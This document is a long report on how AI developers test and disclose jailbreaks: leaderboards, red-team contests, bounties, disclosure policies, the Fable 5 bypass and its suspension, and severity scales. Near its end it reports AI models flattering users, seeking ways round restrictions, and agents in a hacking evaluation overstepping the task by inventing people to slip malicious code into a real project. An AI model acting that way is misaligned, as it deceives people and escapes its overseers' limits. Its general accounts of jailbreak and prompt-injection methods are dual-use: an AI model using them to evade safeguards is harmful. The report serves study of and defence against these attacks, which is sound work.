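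The best-documented case is DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a Chinese model that FAR.AI tested in May 2026. *Security Stress Test* (2026) reports that attacks requiring little skill succeeded 98–100% of the time in every domain. One was a public jailbreak for the previous DeepSeek model that worked unchanged. FAR.AI then used a jailbroken copy of DeepSeek-V4-Pro to help write the harmful goals for its leaderboard.

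Davies put open-weight models at 15 times easier to jailbreak than closed ones, although AISI found some closed models that were no harder to jailbreak than open-weight ones. Testers comparing the two have to decide which safeguards to count. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026), which introduces the benchmarking firm's safety ranking, tests closed models through the developer's own service and open-weight models without any safety classifiers. This seems right, because an attacker would not install a classifier that blocks his own requests. But a developer who releases a good classifier alongside an open-weight model gets no credit for it, even though honest businesses might use it. Gray Swan and Scale supported the ranking's launch, so it is not fully independent of the other rankings.

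Open-weight models limit what safeguards on closed models can achieve. Even if closed models became impossible to jailbreak, an attacker could still use an open-weight model such as DeepSeek-V4-Pro. A closed model's safeguards therefore matter most for the things it can do that no open-weight model can.

### Red teaming or safeguards in general

The leaderboard does not list what each company spent, so it cannot show directly whether the best-defended companies did more red teaming. Red teaming is also only one possible cause of stronger defenses. GovAI's *Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI* lists testing before release as one of five practices, along with filtering the training data, later safety training, monitoring and access control.

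Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro resisted the attacks in biology but failed in all the other domains, so their developers evidently knew how to protect a model and had done it in only one domain. FAR.AI also sent the technical requests without a jailbreak and recorded how often each company's system blocked them before the model began to answer.

| System | Biological | Chemical | Cyber | Explosives | Radiological and nuclear |
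|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 80.6% | 38.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 2.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 97.2% | 2.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 80.6% | 2.8% | 80.6% | 5.6% | 19.9% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Google's filter stopped nearly every biology request but no cyber requests, which matches Gemini 3.1 Pro's resistance to the attacks in biology and its failure in cyber. Early blocking explains only part of the results, though. GPT-5.6 Sol blocked almost no chemistry requests at this stage and still had no universal jailbreak there, so its other layers must have stopped the attacks. Grok 4.5 blocked more than a third of the same requests, yet it was easier to break in chemistry than in any other domain.

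Gleave says developers emphasise biology partly because they started there, their voluntary commitments focused on it, and safeguards take about a year to prepare. Biology also has a clearer line between dangerous and ordinary questions, whereas making chemical weapons has much in common with legitimate manufacturing. Timm and colleagues likewise attribute the strongest results to more than a year of work on layered defences, which Anthropic deployed in May 2025 and OpenAI in July 2025. That work included a great deal of red teaming, so the effects of the two are hard to separate.

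A lack of red teaming is a poor explanation for the worst results. FAR.AI took most of its techniques from public sources, and DeepSeek could have found the jailbreak for its old model by searching the web. Gleave also describes reporting universal jailbreaks of similar severity to different companies. One treated the problem as its highest priority, while another replied that fixing it was "not on our roadmap". A company that responds like this would gain little from more red teaming, because it has chosen not to act on the findings it already has.

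Developers could settle much of this by disclosing which of the 67 techniques their own teams had tried before July, and what happened next. If Google and SpaceXAI, which makes Grok, had never tried the successful combinations, they needed better red teaming. If they had tried them and released the models anyway, they needed to make repairs a higher priority or spend more on them.

### What a public ranking does to incentives

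Before rankings like these, developers got little commercial credit for good safeguards, because customers could see the false positives but not the attacks that the safeguards stopped. Publishing a cost to jailbreak shows customers how well the safeguards resist attack. FAR.AI hopes that this will lead developers to compete on security. It gave companies an unredacted report before publication so that they could fix their models.

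Test results can embarrass a developer only if they name the company. An average drop of 20 points doesn't show whose model did badly. The first version of the MLCommons benchmark reported averages and left public leaderboards with identified results to a later version.

It is too early to tell whether FAR.AI's ranking has changed what developers do. In FAR.AI's tests, Gemini 3.1 Pro was far weaker in chemistry than in biology, whereas Gemini 4 Neon has similar break rates for the two in Gray Swan's tests. Google may have extended its biology safeguards to other domains after the ranking, or it may already have been doing so. The tests are also too different to establish that anything changed.

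A ranking can also reward the wrong improvements. FAR.AI did not test harmless requests, so a company could raise its score by blocking more requests of every kind, including harmless ones. When Gleave asked Claude Fable 5 how sake is fermented, the system treated this as a biology question and passed him to a weaker model. Artificial Analysis tries to avoid the problem by scoring models both on refusing harmful requests and on answering harmless ones of the same type, although it gives refusals more weight.

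A fixed list of attacks also tempts developers to train their models against the list. FAR.AI held back some of its attacks and Gray Swan keeps its test questions private, so developers can't memorise them. But FAR.AI's ranking gives the leaders no reason to improve further, because Anthropic and OpenAI share a lower bound and a model ten times harder to break would be ranked in the same place.

The ranking may also help attackers choose which model to try first, and they need to break only one. At FAR.AI's headline prices, someone with $300 could break either Grok 4.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro. If SpaceXAI raised the cost of breaking Grok to $1,000, Grok would move up the ranking and the attacker would switch to Gemini. That attacker would run out of options among the four models only if both companies improved, and neither can make the other do so.

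Companies may not agree on which jailbreaks need fixing. In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, proposed a common severity scale. It grades a jailbreak by how much capability it unlocks, how widely it works and how easy it is to use (Ferreira, 2026, *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*). If developers adopted the scale and published their grades, outsiders could at least see when two companies had received equally serious reports and only one had fixed the flaw.

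## Public competitions, bounties and reports from outsiders

Many of the people who find jailbreaks don't work for the developers, who can't fix jailbreaks they don't know about. Some of these people enter public contests with cash prizes, some join a developer's private bounty programme, and others send the company what they have found. The contests have produced tens of thousands of working attacks, but someone who finds a dangerous jailbreak outside a contest may struggle to get a developer to look at it.

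### What crowds have found

The first large public exercise took place in August 2023 at DEF CON, a hacker convention in Las Vegas. In a quiz-style contest, people tried to get past models' safeguards on privacy, accurate information and harm to society. The models came from Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and four other developers, according to the organisers' press release, *More Than 2,200 Participants Exchange More Than 165,000 Messages* (Business Wire). *Generative Red Team Challenge Initial Data* counts 2,244 participants, 17,469 conversations and 164,208 messages.

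That is about eight conversations per person, enough to try some familiar tricks but rarely enough to develop a difficult attack. The White House's *Red-Teaming Large Language Models to Identify Novel AI Risks* (2023) called the event a prototype and credited it with helping create norms for outside testing. The next year's event was closer to professional practice. According to CSET's *Revisiting AI Red-Teaming* (2024), participants no longer searched for one-off prompts and instead worked on reporting flaws in a single model.

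Gray Swan has since run longer contests with AI agents as the targets. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes one it held with AISI in March and April 2025. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes another from late 2025.

| | Spring 2025 | Late 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | Nearly 2,000 | 464 |
| Models | 22 | 13 |
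| Scenarios | 44 | 41 |
| Attempts | 1.8 million | 272,000 |
| Successful attacks | Over 62,000 | 8,648 |
| Prizes | $171,800 | $40,000 |

In the spring contest, people tried to make agents break their own rules, for example by revealing another patient's medical records. Prompt injections succeeded in 27.1% of sessions, compared with 5.7% for attacks typed directly to the agent. The later contest allowed only prompt injections. In most scenarios, an attack succeeded only if the agent also concealed it in its final reply, which is often all a user reads.

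Every model in both contests failed at least once. In the later contest, the share of attempts that succeeded ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Participants could see the whole conversation and knew exactly which action they had to make the model take, so Dziemian and colleagues treat these rates as an upper bound for attacks limited to one turn.

The prizes came to less than $5 per successful attack in both contests, excluding the cost of the platform, judging and computing. In the later contest, the number of successful attacks overstates the number of separate flaws, because the organisers removed only exact duplicates, and one trick can appear in hundreds of slightly different wordings. The organisers also found that successes kept rising in proportion to attempts until the end, but many of these may have been rewordings too. Participants may therefore have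 been running out of new ideas even though they were still finding attacks that worked.

A crowd's main advantage is that only one person has to think of an attack. Suppose one tester in a hundred would think of a certain trick. A team of ten has about a 10% chance of finding it, while a contest with 464 participants has a 99% chance. The advantage disappears if the attack needs knowledge that nobody in the crowd has, such as enough virology to tell a good answer from a bad one.

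The evidence supports this fairly well. The crowd that Nasr and colleagues assembled did better than an automated search, but experts working outside one of Anthropic's bounties found universal jailbreaks that the participants had missed. Dziemian and colleagues also note that a few skilled people had a disproportionate influence on their results, so a contest may be useful partly for finding them. These results don't show how many of the attacks the developers' own teams already knew about.

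### Attacks that carry over to other models

After both contests, the organisers tried the successful attacks on other models. According to Zou in *Current State of AI Agent Security*, 15–50% of them worked there too. In the spring contest, models from the same developer tended to share weaknesses. One attack template, which needed only the harmful task filled in, broke Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash in 58% of scenarios and Meta's Llama 3.3 70B in 33%.

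CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* reports that attacks developed against the more robust models were particularly likely to work on the less robust ones, but not the reverse. Some of the overlap may be because participants could adapt a strategy that had worked on one model for use on others. Even so, a good collection of old attacks gives an attacker a large advantage. The spring organisers selected 4,700 of the best attacks and ran them against 19 models, including two that had not been in the contest. Most of the models broke their rules in nearly every scenario within 10 to 100 tries.

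The organisers kept most of these attacks private and used them as benchmarks. After the later contest, each participating developer received the attacks on its own models and on open-weight ones, while AISI and CAISI received everything. CAISI plans to use the data to improve its own tests.

Developers evidently find the contests worth paying for. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the developer Reflection, lists six rounds of the prompt injection contest between late 2025 and August 2026. Reflection is also co-sponsoring a three-week bounty on agents as companies deploy them. Kahn (2026), in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*, reports $300,000 in prizes for the October relaunch.

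In Gray Swan's November contest, the share of attempts that succeeded ranged from 0.3% against GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4% against Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. The range was about as wide a year earlier, but the models, scenarios and participants had all changed, so the figures can't show whether developers made good use of the earlier contests' findings.

### How a bounty works

Jailbreak bounties concentrate on weapons and pay far more per finding than contests do. Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* and OpenAI's biology programme follow much the same steps.

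1. The researcher applies. Anthropic sends invitations through HackerOne, while OpenAI asks for a name, an affiliation and relevant experience.
2. The researcher signs a non-disclosure agreement (NDA). Anthropic then shares its harmful biology questions and gives free access to a copy of its latest model with the current classifiers.
3. The researcher looks for a universal jailbreak and submits it. Under OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026), a single prompt had to get all five questions answered in a new chat without triggering moderation.
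4. The developer grades the submission. Anthropic uses an internal rubric for detail and accuracy, and the decision is entirely its own.
5. The developer pays. Anthropic offers up to $35,000 for a new universal jailbreak. OpenAI doubled its reward to $50,000 in July 2026, and both companies may pay less for a partial success.
6. The developer repairs the flaw, or decides not to. Neither company's programme page gives a deadline.

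Only a few participants win these large rewards. Participants in Anthropic's bounty on its first classifiers earned an average of roughly $13 to $30 an hour. A good hacker may also earn more by looking for ordinary software flaws. Pogorelec (2026), in *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses*, reports that an exceptional critical finding in OpenAI's bug bounty can now earn more than three times the reward for a universal jailbreak.

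### What each developer accepts

Most software companies that run bounties want reports of flaws that let attackers steal data or hijack accounts, and jailbreaks don't fit well into these programmes. OpenAI's public bounty for AI safety problems, opened in March 2026, accepts prompt injections that work at least half the time but leaves jailbreaks to the company's private campaigns. Anthropic also excludes jailbreaks from its public security bounty, but it provides an email address for reporting them.

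| Developer | How an outsider can report a jailbreak | Top reward | May the finder publish? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Private biology programme, by application | $50,000 | No, the NDA covers all findings |
| Anthropic | Private biology programme, by application | $35,000 | Only with consent, even after a repair |
| Anthropic | Public programme for cyber jailbreaks of Claude Fable 5 | None | Yes, after agreeing on the timing |
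| Google DeepMind | Feedback button or legal form in the product | None | No agreement to sign |
| Meta | No dedicated route | None | No agreement to sign |
| SpaceXAI | Email address | None | No agreement to sign |

The wider industry is even less open. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025) examined the policies of 264 companies that sell AI products. Of these companies, 36% had no public channel for reporting any kind of flaw, and only 18% mentioned AI flaws. Eight of the eleven policies that dealt with jailbreaks excluded them, whereas all nine that mentioned unauthorised access to data accepted reports of it. The paper also compared the policies with 320 public incidents. Most of the incidents concerned harmful content, which the policies often leave out.

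Google excludes jailbreaks partly because a jailbreak "impacts a user's own session", one of two reasons Piao and colleagues quote. That test makes sense in conventional security, where a flaw matters when it lets one person harm another customer, but it misses the people most at risk from a jailbreak. A jailbreak gives the user what he asked for, and if that was help making a weapon, the victims may never have used the product.

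Google's other reason is that "fully mitigating" the problem may be infeasible. AISI's repeated success against GPT-5.6 suggests this is true. But a developer can repair one jailbreak without eliminating them all, as software companies do with other flaws. Peng and colleagues showed that a single example can be enough to block most attacks of the same kind.

A better argument for keeping jailbreaks out of an open bounty is that most of them don't matter. OpenAI gives the examples of a model using rude language or repeating something easily found with a search engine. A company that paid for these would receive thousands of reports and might overlook a serious one. That is a reason to set a high threshold for severity, but a company can do so and still accept reports of jailbreaks for chemical weapons.

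### The complaint about silence

Barton-Cooper and Gleave, who find jailbreaks professionally, criticize these arrangements in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (August 2026). They object that most developers offer no proper channel for reporting jailbreaks, that existing channels require researchers to stay silent indefinitely, and that developers grade the severity of flaws in their own models.

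Barton-Cooper had tried one of the weaker channels in October 2025, when he emailed SpaceXAI about a universal jailbreak. His screenshots included redacted evidence of step-by-step guidance on a chemical weapon, but he received only an automated reply. The pair also tried Google's feedback tools, which let a user mark an answer as unsafe but not describe the method that produced it, which a developer would need to fix the flaw. FAR.AI, which Gleave runs, has contacts at most developers and they listen to it, but he reports that they dispute how serious its findings are and decide for themselves when to act.

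Anthropic's security policy invites researchers outside the bounties to report weapons jailbreaks by email, so their claim that these researchers have nowhere safe to report them is too strong. Anthropic also promises an acknowledgement within three business days and no legal action against people who act in good faith. It is less clear whether those promises cover jailbreak reports, because the policy places jailbreaks outside the programme to which the promises belong.

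There is a strong case for keeping a jailbreak confidential while it still works, because others can reuse a public one within minutes, as AISI did. Anthropic's draft scale for cyber jailbreaks likewise scores a technique higher if it is public and lower if a trusted reporter has kept it secret. The developer also has to keep its test questions secret, or the next participant could prepare for them.

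Secrecy that continues after the repair, as Anthropic's terms require, is harder to justify. A jailbreak repaired on one model may still work on others, and the contest results make that a real concern. This is the best argument for continued secrecy, but also the best argument for telling other developers. Barton-Cooper and Gleave say the agreements do not clearly permit that either. They propose keeping full prompts and harmful answers confidential, letting researchers describe their work in general terms after a repair or a fixed period, and always allowing reports to governments and other affected developers.

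Secrecy may also deter some of the best testers. The evidence is thin and comes mainly from complaints on the forum Hacker News about OpenAI's GPT-5.5 bounty. One commenter was interested in the work but reluctant to sign a nondisclosure agreement.

Anthropic's draft scale for grading jailbreaks improves on a private rubric. It adds up scores for how much the jailbreak helps an attacker, how many tasks it works on, and how easy it is to use and to find. The company may raise the resulting grade but not lower it. However, it still chooses the four scores. A developer that wanted a low grade could decide that the model had told the attacker little that other tools would not, and a zero on the first score ends the calculation.

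### Reasons not to know

Developers like to announce that outside testers failed to break a model. Accepting even one universal jailbreak as valid would spoil the announcement, so a developer that judges reports of flaws in its own model has a reason to be strict about what counts. A researcher who thinks a decision is unfair could normally put pressure on the company by publishing the evidence and embarrassing it, but an NDA prevents this.

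Legal risk may have a similar effect. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite legal scholars who warned in 2024 that developers might avoid documenting risks, because "creating such a record might later help plaintiffs establish negligence." If a jailbroken model helped someone commit an attack, the victims' lawyers could use warnings the developer had left unanswered as evidence.

Worry about liability probably explains why a company has no reporting channel better than it explains why a company ignores an email. The researcher who sent the email has a copy, so a company that never opened it could look worse in court than one that investigated and made a reasonable effort. A company without a channel receives fewer reports. Barton-Cooper and Gleave offer as evidence of this worry that OpenAI testified in April 2026 for a bill that would limit developers' liability in cases of mass harm, before backing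 away from the bill, but this shows a concern about lawsuits in general. SpaceXAI's silence could just as easily have come from an overworked safety team.

Competition gives developers a further reason to keep their findings private. A developer might pay $35,000 for a jailbreak that also works on a rival's model. If it shares the jailbreak, the rival gets the finding for free and can fix a weakness that customers might have noticed. The public is safer, but the developer that paid gets little of the benefit.

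The contest results suggest that this problem is worst for the best-defended companies. Attacks that beat a robust model tend to work on less robust ones, and the reverse is less common. A leading developer that shared its findings would therefore give much more than it received. The contest's rules also limit sharing between developers. Google received the attacks on Gemini but not those on Claude, even though attacks that beat the most robust model were especially likely to beat the least robust one too.

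Outside pressure can overcome these motives. Barton-Cooper and Gleave argue that Anthropic's cyber programme is open because the government intervened over Claude Fable 5. Their reason is that the company's biology programme remains closed, even though it deals with a risk at least as serious.

### Protecting the researcher and passing the report on

Someone who tests a model for dangerous answers usually breaks its terms of use. In security research, companies address this with safe harbour clauses, in which they promise not to sue people who test in good faith. Piao and colleagues found such a clause in 67% of the policies that mentioned AI flaws and 18% of the others. But if a policy excludes jailbreaks, its safe harbour may not cover someone who finds one. In *HackerOne Joins Call for Action on AI Third-Party Evaluation and Flaw Disclosure*, Cohen and Sherrets describe their company's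 campaign for stronger legal protection. HackerOne runs bounties as a business and would gain from more of this research, as would anyone who wants flaws reported.

A researcher whose jailbreak works on several models also has to tell each developer separately. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and found that their forms had between 7 and 53 fields. Only three systems allowed anonymous reports. Many AI researchers did not know that OpenAI's and Anthropic's channels existed. Developers complained that most forms asked only for the model's name, although developers also needed the version and how the person reporting the flaw had accessed it.

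FLARE-AI, the tool the team built in response, has six required questions and shows others only when they are relevant. It produces one report in a standard format, which the researcher can send to several developers, databases and security bodies at once. In July, *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* (Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre, 2026) announced a working demonstration, but it delivered reports to only a few organisations. One recipient is CERT/CC, a centre at Carnegie Mellon University that has coordinated the repair of software flaws since 1988. According to the university's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms*, the centre's experts review each report and, if it seems warranted, arrange disclosure to the companies affected.

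This solves the problem of where to send a report, but it doesn't oblige developers to act. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want a clearing house with more authority. It would grade every jailbreak by one standard, notify all affected developers and relevant governments at the same time, and give developers a limited period to fix the flaw before the researcher could publish. Developers would fund the rewards. The clearing house would also publish how long each developer took to fix its flaws, which would measure effort better than anything now public.

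Such a body would solve some of the incentive problems. A developer could no longer choose its own grade, and no single company would have to pay for a finding that helped its rivals. But the body would hold working jailbreaks for every major model, which would make it an attractive target for thieves. It would also need a separate policy for open-weight models, since developers cannot fix the copies already in use.

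Developers can already share findings more privately through a Frontier Model Forum agreement, which lets Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and other members exchange information about jailbreaks and defences. Barton-Cooper and Gleave ask the companies to publish how much they use it. Without those figures, outsiders can't tell whether the best-defended developers share their most useful findings. A separate industry alliance has drafted a scheme called SAFE, which would collect confidential reports of incidents and near misses and warn the companies affected. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported in early August that the alliance had more than 120 members, but that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had not joined.

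## Case reports of flaws and incidents after testing

A government can learn of a flaw from an outsider before the developer has fixed it. Claude Fable 5, Anthropic's most capable public model, went off the market for almost three weeks in June 2026 because of such a report.

A case like this shows that a failure is possible, and often how it happened. It can't show how often testing prevents failures, because a flaw that a developer fixes before release causes no incident to report. If ten models cause incidents after release, the public record looks the same whether testing prevented ninety other incidents or none.

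### Fable 5 before and after release

Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June alongside Claude Mythos 5. Both use the same underlying model, which Anthropic considered better at hacking than any other. Anthropic lifted the cyber safeguards on Mythos 5 and gave it only to a small group of companies that defend important software. Fable 5 was available to everyone, with classifiers that pass requests about hacking, biology and chemistry to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic set the classifiers to block too much rather than too little, and they were triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions.

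The model had been tested extensively. An outside bug bounty ran for more than 1,000 hours without producing a universal jailbreak. One outside partner sent single requests for help with planning attacks, writing exploits and evading defences, with and without 30 public jailbreak techniques, and the model complied with none of them. SC Media's *Mythos-level Fable model released to public* reports that the testing firm 10a Labs tried for 20 hours to get ransomware from Opus 4.8 running behind Fable's safeguards, and failed. Another firm, Trajectory Labs, exploited a flaw in the Firefox browser after five days of work, though against an earlier version of the safeguards. AISI had also made progress towards a universal jailbreak in a brief test.

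Within two days of Fable 5's launch, researchers at Amazon found a bypass. Using it, they got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. Willison (2026), in *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, quotes Anthropic's description of the method, which amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws.

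Amazon promptly told Anthropic about the finding. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that the finding then reached the government partly by accident. On 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned it on a call with White House officials about something else. They encouraged him to tell the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, which he did the same day, adding that the hacking abilities of every company's frontier models worried him. *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (Axios, 2026) reports that at least five other companies also called senior officials that evening and the next morning.

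On 12 June the government gave Anthropic 90 minutes to take both models down. Soon after 5 p.m., Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick put them under export controls by letter, so Anthropic needed permission before any foreign national could use them. The rule covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone. Willison, a programmer who had been sending Fable 5 a greeting every minute to see when it would stop answering, lost access at 9:59 p.m.

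### Two accounts of one flaw

The administration and Anthropic disagree about how the company behaved. In Axios' *They screwed us* (2026), a source familiar with the administration's thinking says Anthropic at first refused to act because it did not consider the issue real. A source close to the company denies this. According to flyingpenguin's *Amazon Told the White House to Kill Anthropic Fable Model*, a White House official called the controls "a last resort after begging them for hours to work with us", whereas Anthropic describes a sudden deadline with no details of the threat. Nearly all of this comes from anonymous sources with a stake in the dispute, and outsiders have no good way to determine which account is right.

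It is more useful to ask how serious the flaw was, because people can test that. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that three less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that every model Anthropic tried, even the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the one exploit. On this evidence, the bypass gave an attacker almost no uplift.

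Anthropic also showed Amazon's report to Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security. She told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with the report's contents, since the researchers had asked the sort of questions defenders ask every day. *Fix this code* (Kahn, 2026) adds that Moussouris found the bypass easy but thought Fable 5's value to defenders outweighed the risk.

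The government published much less. CNAS notes that the administration described the flaw as a jailbreak reported by a "highly credible trusted partner". That description doesn't include what the jailbreak unlocked. CNAS took no position on how severe the flaw was. According to CNAS, the controls came after Anthropic failed to repair the flaw and disable access at once, and the real problem was that the government had no established way to judge such a report.

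The published evidence favors Anthropic's side of this argument. But weaker models can find easy flaws, so their matching Fable 5 on Amazon's examples doesn't establish what the same bypass would have produced on harder code. Anthropic says the technique exposed none of the model's unique abilities. To test that claim convincingly, someone other than Anthropic would need to use the bypass on software whose flaws only a Mythos-class model can find.

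The government's reaction is a poor guide to how serious the flaw was. The Pentagon and Anthropic had already fallen out over military uses of the company's models, and officials were unhappy about which foreign companies had access to the earlier Mythos model. According to press reports that Herrera and Nolan cite, the National Security Agency was pushing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 was released. However, a source close to Anthropic told Axios that the company had notified the government of the release several times and heard no objection.

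The case doesn't contradict the test results either. Most of the testers were looking for universal jailbreaks or sending openly hostile requests, but Amazon's bypass was narrow and looked like ordinary maintenance. The government then acted on a kind of finding that Anthropic had treated as minor in its tests. A developer can pass every test it has set itself and still have its product withdrawn if the people with the power to do so use a different threshold.

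### Amazon's several interests

Amazon had invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic, sells access to Claude through its cloud business, and was among the first partners to receive Mythos for defensive work. It also develops its own AI models. It stood to lose from the suspension as an investor and gain from it as a rival, and it had cloud customers to protect from attack. Any of these interests could explain the call, and so could the simplest possibility, that Jassy was worried. Herrera and Nolan could not establish whether he expected the controls.

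His motive would matter less if the government could check such reports itself. Every large developer has rivals that can red-team its models and might profit from the result. If officials act on the reporter's reputation, a company can badly damage a competitor with a minor finding. Officials who reproduce the finding first can make use of even a spiteful report.

The episode may also affect future testing. A developer that has seen a partner's report lead to a shutdown may become more careful about which partners it lets test its models. Or it may decide to find such bypasses itself before somebody else does. Nobody has measured which effect is larger.

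### What the repair did

Anthropic retrained the classifier, which now blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

Anthropic sets a classifier's threshold to block plainly harmful requests, such as one for a working chain of exploits, along with ambiguous requests and some that are probably harmless. It calls this last group the safety margin. A jailbreak that only gets requests in this margin past the classifier has defeated it without reaching anything dangerous. Anthropic says every jailbreak of Fable 5 reported by the end of June fell within the safety margin or, at worst, among the ambiguous requests.

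If that is right, the new classifier mostly stops people from doing something harmless, and its benefit was largely political, in that it got the model back. Anthropic says the classifier flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, but gives no figure. Debugging is one of the most common uses of these models, so even a small increase would affect many programmers.

Researchers at CAISI examined both the old and the new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, which had imposed the controls. If Anthropic's account is accurate, its researchers thought well of safeguards that the government had found unacceptable.

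Other claims to have broken Fable 5 have been harder to assess. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic's Fable 5 Model Jailbroken Within Days*, wrote that the restriction on cyberattacks "was bypassed within days", which is true if any bypass counts. The journalist Eduard Kovacs reports that Anthropic responded to a separate public claim by saying that some of the researcher's examples had not come from Fable 5 and that the others contained only general information from public sources. When the two sides have not agreed on how to grade an output, one can call it a success and the other a failure.

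### Grading a jailbreak's severity

Anthropic responded with a draft scale for grading jailbreaks, Cyber Jailbreak Severity, which it began developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The scale scores each jailbreak on four axes, and the scores add up to one of five levels, from CJS-0 (informational) through low, medium and high to CJS-4 (critical). CNAS independently proposed four axes that partly overlap with Anthropic's.

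| What the grader asks | Anthropic's axis | CNAS's axis |
|---|---|---|
| How far does it take an attacker beyond existing tools? | Capability gain | Unlocks |
| How many kinds of request does it work on? | Breadth | Universality |
| Does it still work in long conversations and agentic tasks? | – | Depth |
| How much work turns it into an attack? | Ease of weaponization | – |
| How easily can other people get hold of it? | Discoverability | Diffusion |

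Each level on Anthropic's scale is supposed to be several times more serious than the one below. That is a reason to add the scores, because adding on a logarithmic scale multiplies the underlying quantities. If each point tripled the danger, a jailbreak that scored two points more than another would be nine times as dangerous. Multiplication also explains why a capability gain of zero ends the calculation at CJS-0, since a technique that gives attackers nothing new is not dangerous, however many people know it.

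Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used logging software that came to light in December 2021. If a jailbroken model could have found the flaw then, when no other tool could, the jailbreak would have been serious, but a jailbreak that leads a model to the same flaw today scores zero because every security scanner already detects it.

Measuring against the alternatives seems right, but the alternatives include other companies' models. When a rival releases a capable model with weak safeguards, the same jailbreak of Fable 5 is rated less severe, and Anthropic has less reason to repair it quickly. If every developer graded this way, each could cite the others' models as a reason to delay. The scale correctly measures what one repair would achieve, but developers could achieve more by repairing their models together.

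The scale would have narrowed the argument in June to capability gain. Nobody disputed that the bypass was easy to use, so it would have scored high on ease of weaponization. Anthropic's account put capability gain at zero, and the bypass would have been rated informational. The government's account put it above zero, in which case the high score for ease would have raised the total. The two sides could have spent the weekend testing for capability gain by running weaker models on the same code.

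CNAS gives depth its own axis, while Anthropic's scale captures it only indirectly. AISI's work on Fable 5 shows why depth matters. The institute's experts had a jailbreak for single exchanges within hours but needed days to extend it to agentic work. CNAS's universality axis also spans domains from hacking to chemical weapons, whereas Anthropic's scale covers only cyber.

The larger difference is who grades the jailbreaks. Anthropic would grade those of its own models, while CNAS would have CAISI and the National Security Agency receive each report, reproduce the attack and its variants, and try it on other companies' models before deciding how serious it is. The response would depend on the grade and range from a simple patch, to limiting access to users with a verified identity, to withdrawing the model. With Fable 5, the government went almost directly to withdrawal. CNAS's process would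 have caught a false alarm, but it might also be slow, and a real emergency could do its damage in less than the three days Fable 5 was on sale before it went offline.

### Failures that nobody was testing for

Amazon's bypass concerned a risk that Anthropic had spent months on, but other flaws get through because no test covers them. The best-known example is an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, which OpenAI released in April 2025 and withdrew within days. The updated model flattered users by praising poor ideas and agreeing with their doubts and anger. OpenAI was particularly worried about this behavior in conversations about mental health.

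In its review of the episode the following month, OpenAI said that the new version had done well on the standard tests and that people who tried it in a limited trial seemed to like it. Some of the company's expert testers had said before the release that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. But OpenAI had no test for flattery, and it released the update because the test and trial results were favourable. It later called this the wrong decision.

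Another part of the cause was a training signal OpenAI had added, based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. People tend to approve of answers that agree with them, so a trial that measures what users like will not detect that a model has learned to please them.

A later case went better. In July 2026, OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* described a model that could work on one problem for a very long time. OpenAI first gave access to a limited number of its own staff and soon saw failures that its pre-deployment tests had missed. Earlier models usually stopped and reported back when they ran into a restriction, but this one often kept looking for a way round it. OpenAI paused access, built new tests from the failures, trained the model further and added monitoring of whole sessions before restoring limited use.

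This was still a failure of testing, but it happened among a small group of employees. A staged release limits the harm from flaws that nobody thought to look for and gives testers real examples to work from. It works best for problems that show up quickly in ordinary use, because a few hundred employees are unlikely to come across a jailbreak that takes a specialist a week to find.

### When the test causes the incident

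Tests of agents' capabilities have also caused harm or come close to it. Testers who want to know how well a model can hack often switch off its safeguards and give it whatever access a human attacker would have, which makes the results more informative but also makes the test more dangerous.

AISI's *Incident Report* describes one such evaluation in late July 2026. In 122 runs, agents built on seven models had to solve hacking challenges in simulated networks. AISI had deliberately given them internet access, mainly so they could download tools, and had switched off the developers' cyber classifiers. In 10 of the runs, agents went beyond the task and acted against real people and organisations. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Mythos 5 and 2 by GPT-5.6 Sol.

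In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project and invented several people to persuade the maintainer to accept it, but the maintainer refused. On 28 July, AISI's security team noticed unusual data leaving its systems, and the institute stopped every run within an hour of the alert. It found no evidence of real-world harm, though it admits that in several cases only someone's vigilance had prevented it.

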